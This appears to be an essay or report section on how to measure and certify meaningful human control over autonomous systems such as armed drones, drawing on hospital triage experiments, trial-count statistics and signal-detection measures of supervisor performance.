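Before the search, an officer could ask the robots' handler whether the robots miss people behind hot walls. Her answer would show whether she knows about this weakness, but not whether she would send the soldiers back into a hot room, or whether the soldiers would hear her in time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that intervening takes causal influence as well as understanding.

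### Knowledge, control and luck

Suppose an armed drone is about to attack a lorry full of drainpipes because its software has classified the lorry as a rocket launcher. A supervisor is watching and can cancel the attack.

| What she believes | What she does | The driver | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is carrying pipes | Cancels in time | Lives | Control |
| It is carrying pipes | Cancels, but the command arrives too late | Dies | Knowledge without control |
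| It is a launcher | Cancels because the battery is low | Lives | Luck |
| It is a launcher | Lets the drone fire | Dies | Neither knowledge nor control |

A test of control has to record what the supervisor knew, what she did and whether it worked. A quiz about the lorry isn't enough, because she could get full marks even if her command arrived too late. Counting dead drivers isn't enough either, since a good result could be luck.

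### Three measures of control in a simulated pandemic

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues tried to measure control in a medical setting. In February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds for COVID-19 patients, 21 volunteers played a doctor deciding who would get one. The volunteers were highly educated and 27 years old on average, and none had a medical background. In each round, they had to divide 16 patients between intensive care (three beds), an ordinary ward (six beds) and home.

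Everyone did the first round alone, then worked with a software agent in three ways, in random order:

- **Advice:** the agent gave statistics and a recommendation, and the human decided.
- **Divided work:** the human and the agent each handled some of the patients.
- **Instructed autonomy:** the agent handled all of the patients, using the ethical guidelines and the moral preferences that the participant had stated beforehand.

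The researchers divided meaningful human control into three components and measured each one separately.

| Component | Meaning | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | The person feels in control | Ratings of overview, time pressure and the division of care, and contentment with four randomly chosen decisions | No significant difference between the designs |
| Normative control | The person makes the team follow an outside authority's rules | Share of decisions that an experienced ambulance nurse judged to fit the guidelines | Highest with divided work, then advice; instructed autonomy was not significantly better than working alone |
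| Moral control | The person makes the team act on her own values | Match between the decisions and the participant's stated views on age, gender, marital status and profession | Close to zero in every design |

According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control with advice and divided work. They did comply more with the guidelines in those conditions, but they did not report having more control. Under instructed autonomy, participants reported less moral strain and liked the task less. More simulated patients survived with advice or divided work than with instructed autonomy.

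Each measure has a weakness that would matter in a military test. For example, one question about subjective control was whether care was well distributed. A participant could agree that it was while having no influence over the agent, just as an officer may be pleased with a strike she could not have stopped.

The researchers point out that the normative measure can count luck as control, because a team may follow the rules by coincidence. It can also count good judgement as failure. Only 54 per cent of decisions fitted the guidelines, partly because there were too few beds. Some participants may also have kept an intensive-care bed free in case a sicker patient arrived later. The nurse would have marked this as a violation, because he judged each patient separately and didn't know how many beds were left. A military lawyer who judged each attack in isolation might make the same mistake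 about an officer who holds fire until a better moment.

The moral measure did not work. The researchers mainly blame their short questionnaire, which asked for opinions without making people think deeply about them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average score was slightly negative (−0.14 on a scale from −1 to +1) even under instructed autonomy, where the agent used the same stated preferences that its decisions were scored against. Symptoms and the shortage of beds probably influenced the decisions far more than the preferences did.

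The sample was small. Everyone also worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement over the solo round. Although the study compares ways of organising control, it can't show how much awareness each one needs, because the researchers did not test what participants knew about the patients or the agent.

### What health professionals did with explanations

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, had earlier tried the same task on seven people with healthcare experience, who thought aloud as they worked and gave interviews afterwards. The agents could explain their confidence, the facts that had influenced them, or why they had chosen one option over another. All seven called the explanations useful in hindsight, but under time pressure they rarely used them. One said of the autonomous agent, "If I read one explanation,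 I miss out on three other patients".

When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many participants took this as a sign to change their decision. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best". But the advice came from the choices of ten people who were not medical experts. One sentence about where the advice came from might have corrected this misunderstanding, while an explanation of why the agent preferred a ward bed would not have.

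None of the professionals felt in control through the values they had set beforehand, even when they thought the agent was following those values. They also felt less responsible for the autonomous agent's decisions. This raises doubt about whether prior control meets the tracing condition, which requires somebody who accepts responsibility for what the system does. It does not prove that prior control fails, since a person can shape an outcome without feeling in control of it.

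When the work was divided, five of the professionals had trouble keeping an overview because the agent kept filling beds they had counted on. Yet this design had the best compliance in the later experiment. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a team can produce good results while its human member loses track of what is happening.

### What carries over to military use

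The method of measuring feelings, compliance and moral choices separately carries over well, because one can clearly change without the others. The difficulty of reading explanations under time pressure probably carries over too.

The ranking of the three designs does not carry over to military AI. The doctors' screen showed every patient, with correct information about each, but a drone's operator may not see the goatherd at all, or may see him labelled as a fighter. Nobody in the hospital was trying to deceive the software, and no radio link failed, though both can happen in war. The agents followed a few simple scoring rules, and a weapon's software may be much harder to predict.

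The moral measure would need a better questionnaire and a different purpose. A military test should measure whether the commander noticed who would be harmed and which alternatives would have spared them, because a weapon should not spare or kill people according to her opinion of their marital status.

### Building an acceptance test

Before allowing anyone to use the drone in combat, an armed force could test in a simulator how well an operator supervises it. The test team starts with the control pattern, which here is real-time control by one person. The team then lists what she has to know and writes scenarios in which the drone is wrong about those things.

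| Required knowledge | Scenario in which the drone is wrong | Correct intervention |
|---|---|---|
| What the target is | It classifies a lorry with drainpipes as a launcher | Cancel |
| Who is nearby | It finds a real launcher but misses a family behind it | Cancel or delay |
| Whether anything has changed | The crew has left the launcher and is surrendering beside it | Cancel or delay |
| What the system is doing | It has lost its satellite signal and drifted outside its permitted area | Cancel and order it back |

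An intervention counts as correct only if it takes effect before the last safe moment and the operator gives a relevant reason for it afterwards. Testers must wait until the run is over to ask for that reason, so that their questions don't prompt her. The simulator should reproduce the real delay on the link, the real controls and her usual workload. If she recognises the pipes but her command arrives late, the whole arrangement has failed the trial, even though she made no mistake.

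Prior control needs a different version of the test, since nobody can intervene during the mission. The commander would write her instructions, and the test team would then run the drone through situations she had not seen. Trying fifty-nine situations on one set of instructions would test only those instructions, so the team would have to give the commander many different missions to learn about her.

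### How many trials are enough

Suppose the force wants 95 per cent confidence that the supervisor intervenes correctly at least 95 per cent of the time when the drone is wrong. If her true success rate were only 95 per cent, her chance of succeeding in all of *n* independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ. The force needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051  
0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

She therefore has to succeed in 59 trials out of 59. If the force allows one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure:

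0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 93. A longer test is more work, but it is fairer to good supervisors:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a supervisor with a true rate of 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The force has to choose the number of trials before the test starts. If it plans 59 trials but extends the test to 93 whenever a supervisor fails once, a supervisor with a true success rate of 95 per cent will pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of at most 5 per cent.

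The trials also have to be independent and represent the missions the force expects. If all 59 are versions of the drainpipe lorry, they mostly test whether the supervisor has learned to recognise drainpipes. Testing one supervisor 59 times doesn't show how her colleagues would perform. If 59 supervisors do one trial each, the result describes supervisors in general but can't certify any one of them.

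A supervisor who sees the drone fail in every second test scenario will stay suspicious. In the air traffic experiments described earlier, people seemed to check less when the automation had always been right. If the drone is wrong once in a hundred real missions, a test with 59 errors at that rate would need 5,900 runs, or more than 490 hours for one person at five minutes each. With one error in every ten runs, the test would take about 49 hours. That is feasible, but it would probably make the supervisor look more vigilant than she will be in service.

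Even a successful test permits a lot of error. A supervisor with a 95 per cent success rate misses one wrong attack in twenty.

### Stopping everything should not pass

A supervisor who cancels every attack would almost pass the test as described so far, and could pass if the examiners accepted vague reasons. The test therefore also needs scenarios in which the drone is right and she should let it continue. If the force wants 95 per cent confidence that she wrongly stops no more than 10 per cent of these, it can use 61 of them and allow her up to two wrongful stops. With the 59 scenarios in which the drone is wrong, this makes 120 trials, which she should take in mixed order.

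Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the search for bad outputs as signal detection. This approach, long used in psychology, separates how well somebody can tell two things apart from how readily she raises the alarm. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of wrong attacks the operator stops, F is the share of right attacks she stops, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose Anna stops 95 per cent of the wrong attacks and 50 per cent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. Beth stops 90 per cent of the wrong attacks and 10 per cent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. Beth is much better at telling wrong attacks from right ones, even though Anna stops more of the wrong ones.

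Beth could also stop 95 per cent of the wrong attacks just by becoming more cautious, but under the usual assumptions she would then stop about 18 per cent of the right ones. To meet both limits, she needs better information or training that helps her tell right attacks from wrong ones.

The limit on wrongful interventions should depend on the mission. If the drone proposes 1,000 attacks and 10 are wrong, a supervisor who wrongly stops 10 per cent of the rest will stop 99 lawful attacks to prevent nine or ten mistakes. This may be acceptable when the target is a launcher that will still be there tomorrow, but much less so when it is firing at a town.

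### Which kinds of awareness can be measured

The acceptance test shows whether supervision works in those scenarios. When supervision fails, the force needs separate measures of awareness to find out what the supervisor was missing.

Situation awareness has the best measures. SAGAT and similar methods have been used for decades. *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), which used SAGAT to study nuclear plant operation, describes it as reliable and valid. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) recommends combining several measures. However, these methods work mostly in simulators. Smith (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, notes that awareness is still hard to measure in real time in real situations.

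Measures of shared knowledge are less developed. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) counts how often a person and an AI independently reach the same judgement, which it calls a "crude measure" of shared situation awareness. The Uruzgan strike showed the weakness of measuring agreement alone.

There appears to be no validated measure of anticipatory awareness designed for operators. The closest is probably the test in *Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* (2019). Its 210 participants, recruited online, considered two topics, such as how smart homes might affect older people in ten years. They had ten minutes per topic to list as many uncertain events as they could, with a possible consequence for each. Trained raters scored the answers for originality, detail and the creative link between event and consequence,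 and counted how many different subjects each person covered.

The scores correlated with measures of creative thinking (0.53) and verbal reasoning (0.39) but not with loneliness or well-being, as expected if the test measures a thinking skill. But the test rewards unusual ideas, and a commander usually needs to think of ordinary events such as funerals. The ratings for originality and detail also use only each person's two best answers, while a commander who thinks of two good possibilities can still kill somebody because she missed a third. The researchers did not try the test on professional analysts or operators.

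*Aware of the Future?* (Lalot, Ahvenharju and colleagues, 2019) presents the Futures Consciousness Scale, which is even less closely tied to the task. The scale assesses a person's general capacity to understand, anticipate and prepare for the future, so a commander could score highly without knowing anything about the valley.

A more direct measure would use recordings of real places. The commander would write instructions for a village, and the test team would check them against recordings of several days there that she had not seen. If the recordings contain 40 morally relevant events and her instructions deal properly with 34, her coverage is 85 per cent. Examiners would not need to imagine the events, though they would still have to decide which ones matter. Researchers would also have to show that commanders with higher coverage cause less harm.

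The remaining kinds of awareness have partial measures:

| Kind | What a tester can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System understanding | Pause a simulation and ask what the system will do next | A standard test that works across systems |
| Moral awareness | Ask who would be affected and which actions would spare them | A validated test for operators; the triage measure did not work |
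| Justified trust | Compare how often she relies on the system with how often it is right in each condition | Evidence that good calibration in a test lasts in service |

Some professions, including dentistry, have tests of moral sensitivity that could serve as models. Measures of control are also immature. Van der Waa and colleagues found no validated questionnaire on control over work with an agent, so they had to write their own for their study.

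### When a result expires

A test result applies to the people, software and conditions tested, so a change in any of them can make the result out of date.

A software update can change the errors a supervisor has to look for. Suppose the new version no longer mistakes drainpipes for launchers but sometimes attacks crop sprayers. It may make fewer mistakes overall, but the supervisor will miss more of them because she is still looking for pipes. In a new theatre, the software may be the same while the vehicles, terrain and civilians' habits differ. A new crew may know the drone and the valley but not which colleague to ask about a doubtful image.

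The force can't simply carry over successes from before a major update. If a supervisor had 50 successes before the update and nine after it, she has passed nine trials with the new version, not 59. Nine successes out of nine support only a success rate of about 72 per cent or more, at the same level of confidence. A small change might justify a shorter retest of the parts it affects, but somebody has to check that the change is small.

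The problem starts earlier with agentic systems, which can change during the test. If an agent remembers each run, the supervisor may face a slightly different system in trial 59 than in trial 1. Testers could restore the same memory before every run, but the results would then apply only if the force also resets the agent in service. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites an earlier American study that found conventional methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Richard and colleagues add that testers need a defined baseline for a system's performance before they can judge whether operators rely on it appropriately.

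Under expiry conditions like those Richard and colleagues recommend, the certificate could lapse after any update to the drone's target recognition, a move to another region, a change of supervisor, or a fixed number of months without practice. It could also lapse if the drone's error rate in service rose above its rate in the test.

The supervisor would struggle to notice that last change, because she sees only her own missions and may never learn which attacks were mistakes. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people such as developers follow a system's performance over many tasks. In a brigade, systemic oversight could be the job of a test officer who collects the results from every crew and has the authority to suspend the drone's use until the supervisors have passed again.
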